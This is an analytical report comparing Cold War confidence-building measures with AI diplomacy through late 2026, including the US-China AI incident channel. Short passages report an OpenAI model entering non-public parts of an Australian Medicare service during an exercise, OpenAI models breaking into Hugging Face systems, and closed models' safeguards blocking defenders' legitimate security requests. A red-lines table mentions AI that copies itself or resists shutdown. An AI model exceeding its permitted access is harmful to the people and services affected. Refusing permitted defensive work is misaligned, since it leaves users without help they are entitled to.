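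Most of these measures make routine behaviour visible, so that unusual behaviour stands out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country holds 20 large exercises a year, and once in 50 years gathers as many troops as for an exercise to attack its neighbour. When the neighbour sees troops gathering, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the country announces 99 per cent of its exercises in advance but would keep an attack secret. Over the 50 years, ten exercises and the attack are unannounced, so the chance that an unannounced gathering is an attack is 1 in 11. The neighbour can relax about the 990 announced exercises.

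An attacker can get around a duty to announce military exercises by announcing the attack as an exercise, so stricter measures also include sending observers to check. A duty to announce still permits exercises by default, but like a default ban, it makes an unannounced exercise a breach whatever its purpose.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, some messages between the American and Soviet leaders took about half a day to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each side had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send a message or answer one. According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup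 radio link through Tangier.

The hotline carried text rather than speech. In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon (2017) explain that a telephone might have led to emotional outbursts, mistranslations and hasty decisions. Their study covers the hotline's first use in a crisis, the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Neither leader used it during the three weeks before the war, as the crisis grew worse. Once the fighting began, they exchanged 19 messages in six days.

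The link was most useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what had happened, and Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson's replies contained no counter-threat, and the war ended that day. Simon and Simon give more credit to level-headed American officials than to the link. They also think its speed can be a drawback. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out how the Americans would react to an intervention, but the leaders finished their exchange before the officer could report.

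FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* says the Washington–Moscow hotline proved its worth in 1967 by preventing misunderstandings about American ships in the Mediterranean. *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War* finds no evidence that it ever averted a nuclear disaster. Both could be true. Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes of use during the Cold War, but when they wrote, researchers had ready access only to the messages from 1967. Miller (2024) notes that leaders can also use a hotline to send threats or false information, and quotes a study that found hotlines useful only when each side trusts the person at the other end.

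### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s Soviet and American warships often bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft practised attacks on the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. In the meantime, on 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes of an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972.

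*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) sets out the terms. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must warn sailors and pilots before doing anything dangerous on the high seas. The agreement sets no minimum distance, so captains have to judge what is safe, but officers of both navies meet every year to review each other's complaints.

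Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 of their warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. These facts suggest that the agreement worked but don't prove it, because relations between the two governments were also improving in the early 1970s.

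The annual meetings provide more direct evidence. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times around one ship, the *Harlan County*, and its commander considered postponing the next meeting. A legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

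Lehman had an interest in praising the navy's work, but the changes are specific, and each side made some. In its review of Winkler's book, Air University, an American military college, concludes that the navies cooperated partly because of the political tension. The agreement was less effective when a government wanted a collision. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in a dispute over whether the Americans had the right to be there.

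### Announcing exercises, from Helsinki to Vienna

An army on exercise looks much like an army about to attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania promised to announce their largest exercises. The promise was a political commitment with no legal force, and in the Soviet Union it covered only territory within 250 km of the country's European borders. In September 1981 the Soviet Union announced an exercise near Poland, where the Solidarity trade union was challenging the communist government, without stating the number of troops, which was about 100,000.

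Negotiators in Stockholm wrote stricter rules in 1986. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), they spent the first eighteen months arguing over whether to issue declarations, as the Soviet side wanted, or to adopt concrete measures. The talks succeeded only after the Soviet Union agreed in late summer 1986 to inspections on its territory. The new rules covered Europe as far as the Urals, and later versions, called the Vienna Document, lowered the thresholds.

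| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required for | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus visits to check its declared forces |

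Under the Stockholm rules, a state could not refuse a request for an inspection. It had to answer within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request, and they could stay for 48 hours. American officers made the first such inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Observers, by contrast, were invited by the host, which organised their programme. OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) required the host to give them a briefing and a map, but allowed it to keep them out of restricted sites.

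The Stockholm rules also contained a small default ban. A state could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it had announced it a year ahead, and exercises with more than 75,000 troops required two years' notice. A government could still hold a large exercise by planning early, which is much easier for training than for a surprise attack.

### What the exercise rules failed to catch

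The thresholds suited the huge armies of the Cold War. The OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, acknowledged in 2010 that Russia and Georgia had fought their war of August 2008 with forces so small that the build-up had not required observers. States also tended to use up the three yearly inspections of a country within the first months, so it faced none for the rest of the year. The 2011 version of the Vienna Document incorporated nine decisions that members had adopted since 2010, according to the OSCE, but left the troop thresholds unchanged. SIPRI (2019), a Swedish research institute, found that local measures had only limited success.

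The rules also let a state wait until an exercise began to announce it, if commanders had called the exercise without warning their own troops. In February 2014, as Russian forces were taking over Crimea, President Putin ordered a snap exercise with about 150,000 troops near Ukraine.

In February 2022 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus for details of a joint exercise with Russia. According to *Vienna Document*, the Russian ambassador to Belarus answered that the forces were below the notification limit and "therefore there is nothing to worry about". Ukraine asked Russia to explain its military build-up and got no answer within the required 48 hours. Two weeks later Russian troops invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus. The Vienna Document had given Ukraine a formal way to ask, and Russia's silence was a warning sign. But satellites had already shown the build-up, and a measure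 designed to prevent misunderstandings could not stop a deliberate invasion. By 2023 Russia had also stopped sending the yearly information about its forces that the document requires.

### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Soviet leaders rejected this as espionage. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, put the idea into practice for most of Europe and North America. Unlike the exercise rules, it was legally binding, but it did not limit weapons.

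A member state could fly an unarmed aircraft anywhere over another member's territory after giving 72 hours' notice. The host sent officers along and could change the route for flight safety, but not to hide a military base. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. The cameras could show objects about 30 cm across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. This mattered most to countries without good satellites.

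Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 observation flights, but nobody has shown that the flights prevented a conflict. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and along part of the Georgian border. The United States restricted some Russian flights in response and left the treaty in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get a guarantee that the remaining members would not share their images with the United States. The treaty is still in force for more than thirty countries, but it no longer covers Russia or the United States, whose forces it was mainly meant to reveal.

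### Notices of missile launches

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of a long-range missile from land or from a submarine. Without notice, a radar crew that sees a missile rise has only minutes to decide whether it is a test. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), at least 24 hours before a launch, each side reports the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The notice is valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one.

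This agreement has outlasted the limits on the missiles. In February 2023 Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. But Russia said it was still sending launch notices, and in November 2024 it warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Alberque and colleagues consider compliance solid, but most of the records are confidential, so they rely partly on the absence of complaints from either side.

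Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed this on to the radar crew. The incident led both governments to plan a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their warning systems. They signed the agreement in 2000, but the centre never opened. Officials argued over funding, taxes and liability, and Russia refused to carry out a related agreement while the United States was building missile defences in Europe.

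A wider version, the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, calls for about 145 states to announce missile and space launches. China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan have not joined. Russia suspended its notices under the code in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending them in 2010, hoping that Russia would resume.

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other at least 72 hours before any five-day period in which they plan to test a ballistic missile. Cruise missiles are exempt. In March 2022 India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 km into Pakistan. The two countries had several hotlines, but India did not use them to warn Pakistan and did not acknowledge the accident until 48 hours later.

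### Biological reports

Since 1987 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to report every year on their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and, since 1991, defence programmes and vaccine factories. Fewer than half sent a report in a typical year until the early 2020s, when the share reached about half. Some reports are incomplete, nobody checks them, and many governments do not make theirs public.

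The Soviet Union submitted reports on its biological activities from the beginning while continuing its secret weapons programme. Its reports therefore gave other governments a less accurate picture of Soviet biology. Satellites and observers can count tanks but not germs, so a state takes a greater risk by lying about a military exercise than about biological work. A voluntary report on biological work is therefore little more reliable than the government that wrote it.

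### Why the model worked less well for Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have had a presidential hotline since 1998. An agreement from the same year provides for regular meetings on safety at sea but contains hardly any rules. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft about seventy miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot disappeared at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days.

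The American and Chinese defence ministries added a telephone link in 2008. Except in an emergency, a caller had to request a conversation 48 hours in advance. Many attempts to use the link failed, partly because the Communist Party wants political control over any contact with the Americans. In 2014 and 2015 the two countries adopted non-binding rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, similar to those of 1972. China refused to apply them in waters it claims, where many of the encounters take place. It suspended most military talks in August 2022, when tensions over Taiwan were high. The following February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Talks resumed after the two presidents met in November 2023.

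Alberque and colleagues attribute this record to disagreement about what causes the danger. American officials mostly fear an accident. Chinese officials object to American ships and aircraft being near their coast at all, and worry that rules for safe encounters would encourage the Americans to take more risks there. They also argue that a copy of the 1972 agreement would treat China as an enemy. Pedrozo, a retired American naval officer, also opposed a copy. He argued that it would raise the prestige of the Chinese navy and would not apply to the fishing boats and coastguard ships that did most of the harassing. The Soviet Union had wanted free access to the oceans as much as the United States did, whereas China and the United States disagree about the law of the sea.

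In another hopeful sign, China told several governments, including the American one, before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The launch was its first of this kind since 1980. China has not agreed to give such notice regularly.

### Cyber weapons, which nobody can count

Software for attacking computers is the nearest precedent for a technology that satellites cannot detect and civilians also use. Security companies, for example, write attack code to test their clients' defences. A state also cannot safely show its cyber weapons to a rival, because the rival would then fix the weaknesses those weapons exploit.

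OSCE members agreed on eleven voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. The measures encourage states to exchange views on threats, consult after an incident, name a contact person and share information about weaknesses in software. None requires a state to declare its cyber weapons or accept an inspection. In May 2024 the United Nations opened a worldwide directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents, which more than a hundred countries have joined. Governments can use the directory to find whom to call, but not to verify what that person says.

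There is little evidence that these measures change what states do. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear notification centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Outsiders cannot tell whether the warning prevented anything, because they do not know which attacks Russia had planned. In 2015 China and the United States each promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye found fewer Chinese break-ins afterwards, but the decline had begun about a year before the promise.

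### Did the measures lead to binding limits?

The best evidence that small steps can lead to binding limits is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990. It limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also limited armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. By 1995 its members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. The treaty relied on detailed data exchanges and on inspections that a state could not refuse. The Soviet Union had first accepted such inspections at Stockholm, and the mandate for the treaty talks came from the series of conferences that began in Helsinki.

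NATO and the Warsaw Pact tried to negotiate force reductions in central Europe from 1973 to 1989. The talks failed, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had. The Helsinki measures were in force for most of that time and did not solve the problem. The Soviet position changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. He wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and in 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops whatever others did. His policy explains both the inspections agreed at Stockholm and the treaty of 1990. The earlier measures probably made that treaty quicker to write and easier to check, but there is little sign that they made Soviet leaders want it.

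In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called the hotline a first step and hoped that "other more encompassing measures" would follow. A treaty banning most nuclear tests came less than two months later. It is unclear how much the hotline contributed to it, because test ban negotiations had begun in 1958 and the Cuban crisis had given both governments a reason to finish them.

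Confidence-building measures sometimes came out of talks about arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several measures against accidental war while negotiating their first limits on long-range missiles, around 1971 and 1972. In 1983 Soviet negotiators refused to discuss new measures separately from an arms treaty. But in 1988 the two sides agreed to launch notices separately from the treaty they were negotiating, so the notices began three years before they signed it and would have survived if the talks had collapsed.

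Elsewhere, governments have adopted one measure after another without accepting limits. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, even during conflicts, but have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. The Hague Code has not expanded since 2002. Negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets, but states continued to submit voluntary reports. In cyber diplomacy, Russia and China have called for new binding rules, while the United States and its allies have preferred existing law, voluntary norms and confidence-building measures.

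Critics can call these measures substitutes for binding agreements, because they let a government appear to act while keeping its freedom of action. That is plausible for cyber weapons, where some governments openly prefer voluntary steps. It is much harder to show that states would have reached a binding agreement without these measures. American objections to biological inspections did not depend on the yearly reports, and India and Pakistan had strong reasons to keep building weapons whether or not they exchanged lists.

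Binding limits have not proved more durable than small confidence-building measures. Russia stopped applying the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and left it in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it. The missile launch notices agreed in 1988 have lasted because each side wants its own tests recognised as tests, and sending a notice has almost no downside. A government that announced a large AI training run might reveal more to its rivals, and they might not consider the run harmless.

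## What states have agreed on AI so far

By December 2026, states had agreed on one convention about AI, several political statements, and a plan for a warning channel between the United States and China. No treaty limits large training runs, and no government has yet promised to notify a rival before starting one.

### The one treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the first ten signatories, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. States are not bound until they ratify it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, and it had none a year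 after opening for signature. China took no part in the negotiations.

Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI, but only where the state itself considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A use that nobody can classify therefore stays legal, so the article does not create a default ban. Even after an assessment, the state may decide that no ban is necessary.

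The convention leaves out most of the activities that worry supporters of a ban on superintelligence. It does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only if the testing could interfere with people's rights. Each state can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. A company could therefore train a dangerous model in a ratifying country without anyone violating the convention.

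### Promises without legal force

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union declared that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They committed to more research and more meetings, but the declaration did not change the legality of any AI activity.

A year later in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement rules out leaving a launch to a machine, but not using an AI system that filters radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and recommends a launch to a president who has a few minutes to decide. It is unclear whether a human controls the decision in that case, so the statement permits such a system by default. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, but each has a strong reason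 of its own not to let a computer start a nuclear war.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". That wording lets a company with a doubtful model decide that testing is not appropriate, and the Call sets no common limit on risk that would override the decision. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

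On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so in practice either country can block an agreement. Until there are new rules, a state may build a weapon that chooses its own targets as long as the weapon can be used in line with the laws of war. A 1977 treaty requires its members to review whether each new weapon is legal, but each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret.

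| Agreement | Legal force | What happens to an unclear activity |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify, once it takes effect | Allowed, unless the state itself decides to ban it |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political | Allowed |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political | Allowed, as long as a human makes the final decision |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Political | Allowed, with outside testing if the signatory thinks it appropriate |
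| Geneva decision, 2026 | A mandate to draft rules | Allowed under the existing laws of war |

### The US-China talks of September 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. By the next attempt, each side suspected the other of using safety concerns against it. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He argued that the United States should keep restricting chip sales to China, but also that a worldwide slowdown would require Chinese cooperation. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A day after the ministry's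 statement, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing.

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers should become more transparent to each other, as with any other activity that crosses borders. The Chinese news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the US kept its chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry later called the New York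 meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva.

President Trump was meanwhile rejecting new restrictions in public, as *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before receiving Xi, he wrote in a post that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice. Relying on prosecutors in this way is a pure form of default permission, since they act after somebody has broken a law.

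Xi then said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". Read literally, this would require a default ban, because a developer that cannot tell whether its next model will stay under control cannot ensure that it does. But Xi did not name a test for control or an authority to apply it. The day before, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, had asked the Security Council for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Xi's statement lacks the word "demonstrably", which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

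China's foreign ministry (2026), in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, lists two steps on AI from the summit, a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a general memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American fact sheet has the same two steps on AI but adds that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list calls it AI throughout. If Washington uses "super intelligence" for every kind of AI, including programs that read chest scans, it will need another term for superintelligence before it can negotiate a ban on it.

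Within days, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The history of confidence-building measures suggests that such dialogue does not automatically lead to global governance.

### What has become of the alert channel

China accepted the American proposal within a week, but the two governments have published very little about how it would work. Treasury Secretary Bessent returned to the proposal in a speech on 10 November, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides also to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list model testing as a subject of the talks. Bessent gave no start date for the alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and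 China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the other side should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions neither the channel nor any other agreement on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global AI rules at the same gathering.

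The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a further understanding, on military AI. He describes it in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no major military operation should begin without a human. The first version would forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, even if a sailor couldn't react in time, while the second would probably allow it. In 2024 both governments published their promise about nuclear weapons in much the same words. This time the details come from the American side, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

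A warning channel needs its own default, because officials will often not know whether an odd event is an incident. Without an agreed threshold, they will stay silent by default. If a needless alert does harm C, through embarrassment and exposed secrets, and a justified one prevents harm H, a government should send the alert when the chance that the incident is real exceeds C/(C + H). If H is 100 times C, that threshold is about 1 per cent. But a government that counts only the harm to itself, say a tenth of the total, would wait until the chance was about 9 per cent. A written duty to report when in doubt would correct for this, and would be far less burdensome than a default ban on the underlying work.

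The channel would have to handle accidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been opened. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the intrusion until September. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have discovered an intrusion from an American company and spent the summer trying to determine whether it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes. A channel between governments wouldn't prevent such a misreading unless companies also had to report incidents like this promptly to their own government.

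### Rival forums and what their members want

American and Chinese leaders both say they fear uncontrolled AI, and analysts generally believe them. But each side also expects to gain from AI at the other's expense. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Experts consulted for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see more room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

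The United States and China would also lose different things under a default ban. American companies mostly sell access to closed models and train them on the best chips, so a limit on the largest training runs would affect them first. China is trying to spread cheaper models whose weights anybody can download, so a ban on releasing weights until somebody had shown them to be safe would hurt Chinese companies more. Each government could therefore support a default ban in principle and propose the version that mainly restrains the other.

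In July 2026 China launched a forum for its own version of AI governance, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization offers developing countries a share in AI, whereas the draft agreement mainly offers them protection from it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council on 23 September that safety measures must not turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

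The warning applies especially to a list of permitted AI activities that two richer countries control. But Pakistan's foreign minister told the same meeting that keeping human judgment and control over AI was the top priority, so the objection is more to who would control the exceptions than to precaution.

Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, gave the Security Council an example of a wrongful ban. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. When Hugging Face staff asked closed American models for help defending themselves, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, presumably because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. The staff used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but this is a real problem for any rule that blocks doubtful requests.

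The United Nations has a forum that includes both camps. Its scientific panel of 40 experts assesses AI's capabilities and risks, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026. The panel could still help with a default ban by giving governments a common account of which activities are unclear and why, so that neither Washington nor Beijing would have to accept the other's experts. On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out two months earlier.

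### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

Guterres's deadline replaces an earlier one, the end of 2026, which governments are about to miss. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by then on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it in September 2025, and the journalist Maria Ressa presented it at the opening of the UN General Assembly. The organisers gave examples of red lines but left the choice to governments.

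| Suggested red line | Closest agreement by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI in command of nuclear weapons | The US-China statement of 2024 |
| Weapons that kill without human control | The Geneva decision to draft rules, and the US-China understanding that Bessent described |
| AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction | None on AI models, though older treaties ban chemical and biological weapons |
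| Mass surveillance and social scoring | None worldwide, though EU law bans some of it |
| AI that copies itself or that people cannot switch off | None |

None of these agreements has an enforcement mechanism for AI. The American and Chinese presidents are due to meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

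Even complete success in agreeing on red lines would have left unclear activities mostly unrestricted. A red line forbids what governments already consider unacceptable, and whatever they cannot classify stays permitted. It becomes a default ban only if governments draw it well short of the danger, as the draft agreement does with training compute. A red line against AI that escapes human control has the same weakness as any ban defined by its outcome. A rule requiring developers to show that a model would stay under control before they train it is much stricter, though a declaration could list both under the same heading.

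### Smaller steps for AI, and the path to limits

In 2023 OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Shoker and colleagues' report on the workshop describes six measures: crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published documents on what a model can do and how its developer tested it, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint exercises in attacking models and handling crises, and shared test data. Many of these depend on companies, which know far more about their models than any foreign ministry does. A navy could carry out the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea by itself, but an AI hotline is of little use to a government unless its companies first tell it about problems.

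Later proposals describe some of the steps between a hotline and a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries first agree on something nobody opposes, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and then create a global alert system. The American and Chinese governments have started with the alerts, which need no verification and don't commit either side to stopping anything.

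Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft agreement does not exist yet. They describe a staged path to it, from declarations to limits. The stages in between matter because a limit on training is of little use until each side knows where the other's chips are. The table below combines measures from the workshop and the draft, roughly in order of how demanding they are for governments.

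| Step between the United States and China | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Declare that advanced AI is dangerous | Done at Bletchley in 2023 |
| Hold regular talks | Agreed, and begun in September 2026 |
| Open a channel for incidents | Agreed, without public rules for using it |
| Exchange methods of testing models | The American side expects it |
| Hold joint exercises | None announced |
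| Declare large clusters of AI chips | Not agreed |
| Accept inspections | Not agreed |
| Limit the size of training runs | Not agreed |
| Ban unlisted training techniques and restrict research | Not agreed |

All existing agreements are in the upper part, where a government gives up almost nothing. The largest jump is from exchanging test methods to declaring chips, because declaring chips is the first step that exposes something a rival could use in a war or a race.

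### Whether a default ban is any nearer

Exchanging test methods is the present step that could help most. A default ban needs a standard of proof, and American and Chinese officials have no common test that a developer could pass. If laboratories in both countries ran the same evaluations and got the same results, they would show some unclear activities to be clearly harmless or clearly dangerous, and the two governments would have less to disagree about in the remaining cases. Alerts could also help, because quick reports of real incidents in a common format would give both governments a better estimate of how likely an unclear activity is to go wrong.

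This assumes that the governments want to know. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", and that it would be enough for the two presidents to create political space by acknowledging the risk. The presidents have done roughly that. But the Soviet Union accepted thorough inspections only after its leader had decided to cut military spending, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. Trump says he aims to win. The voluntary White House Accord lets companies continue training while auditors watch, and Chinese law does not restrict training as long as the public cannot use the result.

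Chip policy may be moving the US and China further from a default ban. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips was still open when the meeting ended. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, and he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the draft agreement will lose much of its leverage, which depends on chips coming from a few suppliers that inspectors can watch. China is also already subject to a default ban that Washington wrote alone, so its officials would have reason to see joining a jointly managed ban as agreeing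 to the same policy.

Although the controls are an obstacle, they also give the United States something to trade. Looser controls were one of Xi's main requests in September, and a government that wants chips badly might accept monitoring of how it uses them. The United States kept the controls out of its alert proposal, which made a quick agreement easier but meant going without offering its most valuable concession.

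Negotiations are also slow compared with the technology. The experts in Geneva have two years to agree on their text on weapons. If negotiators began work today on a training limit of 10^24 FLOP and took as long, the limit would have to be about 10^23 to give the same protection, at the threefold yearly improvement that the draft assumes. By then, more companies would have something to lose from it.
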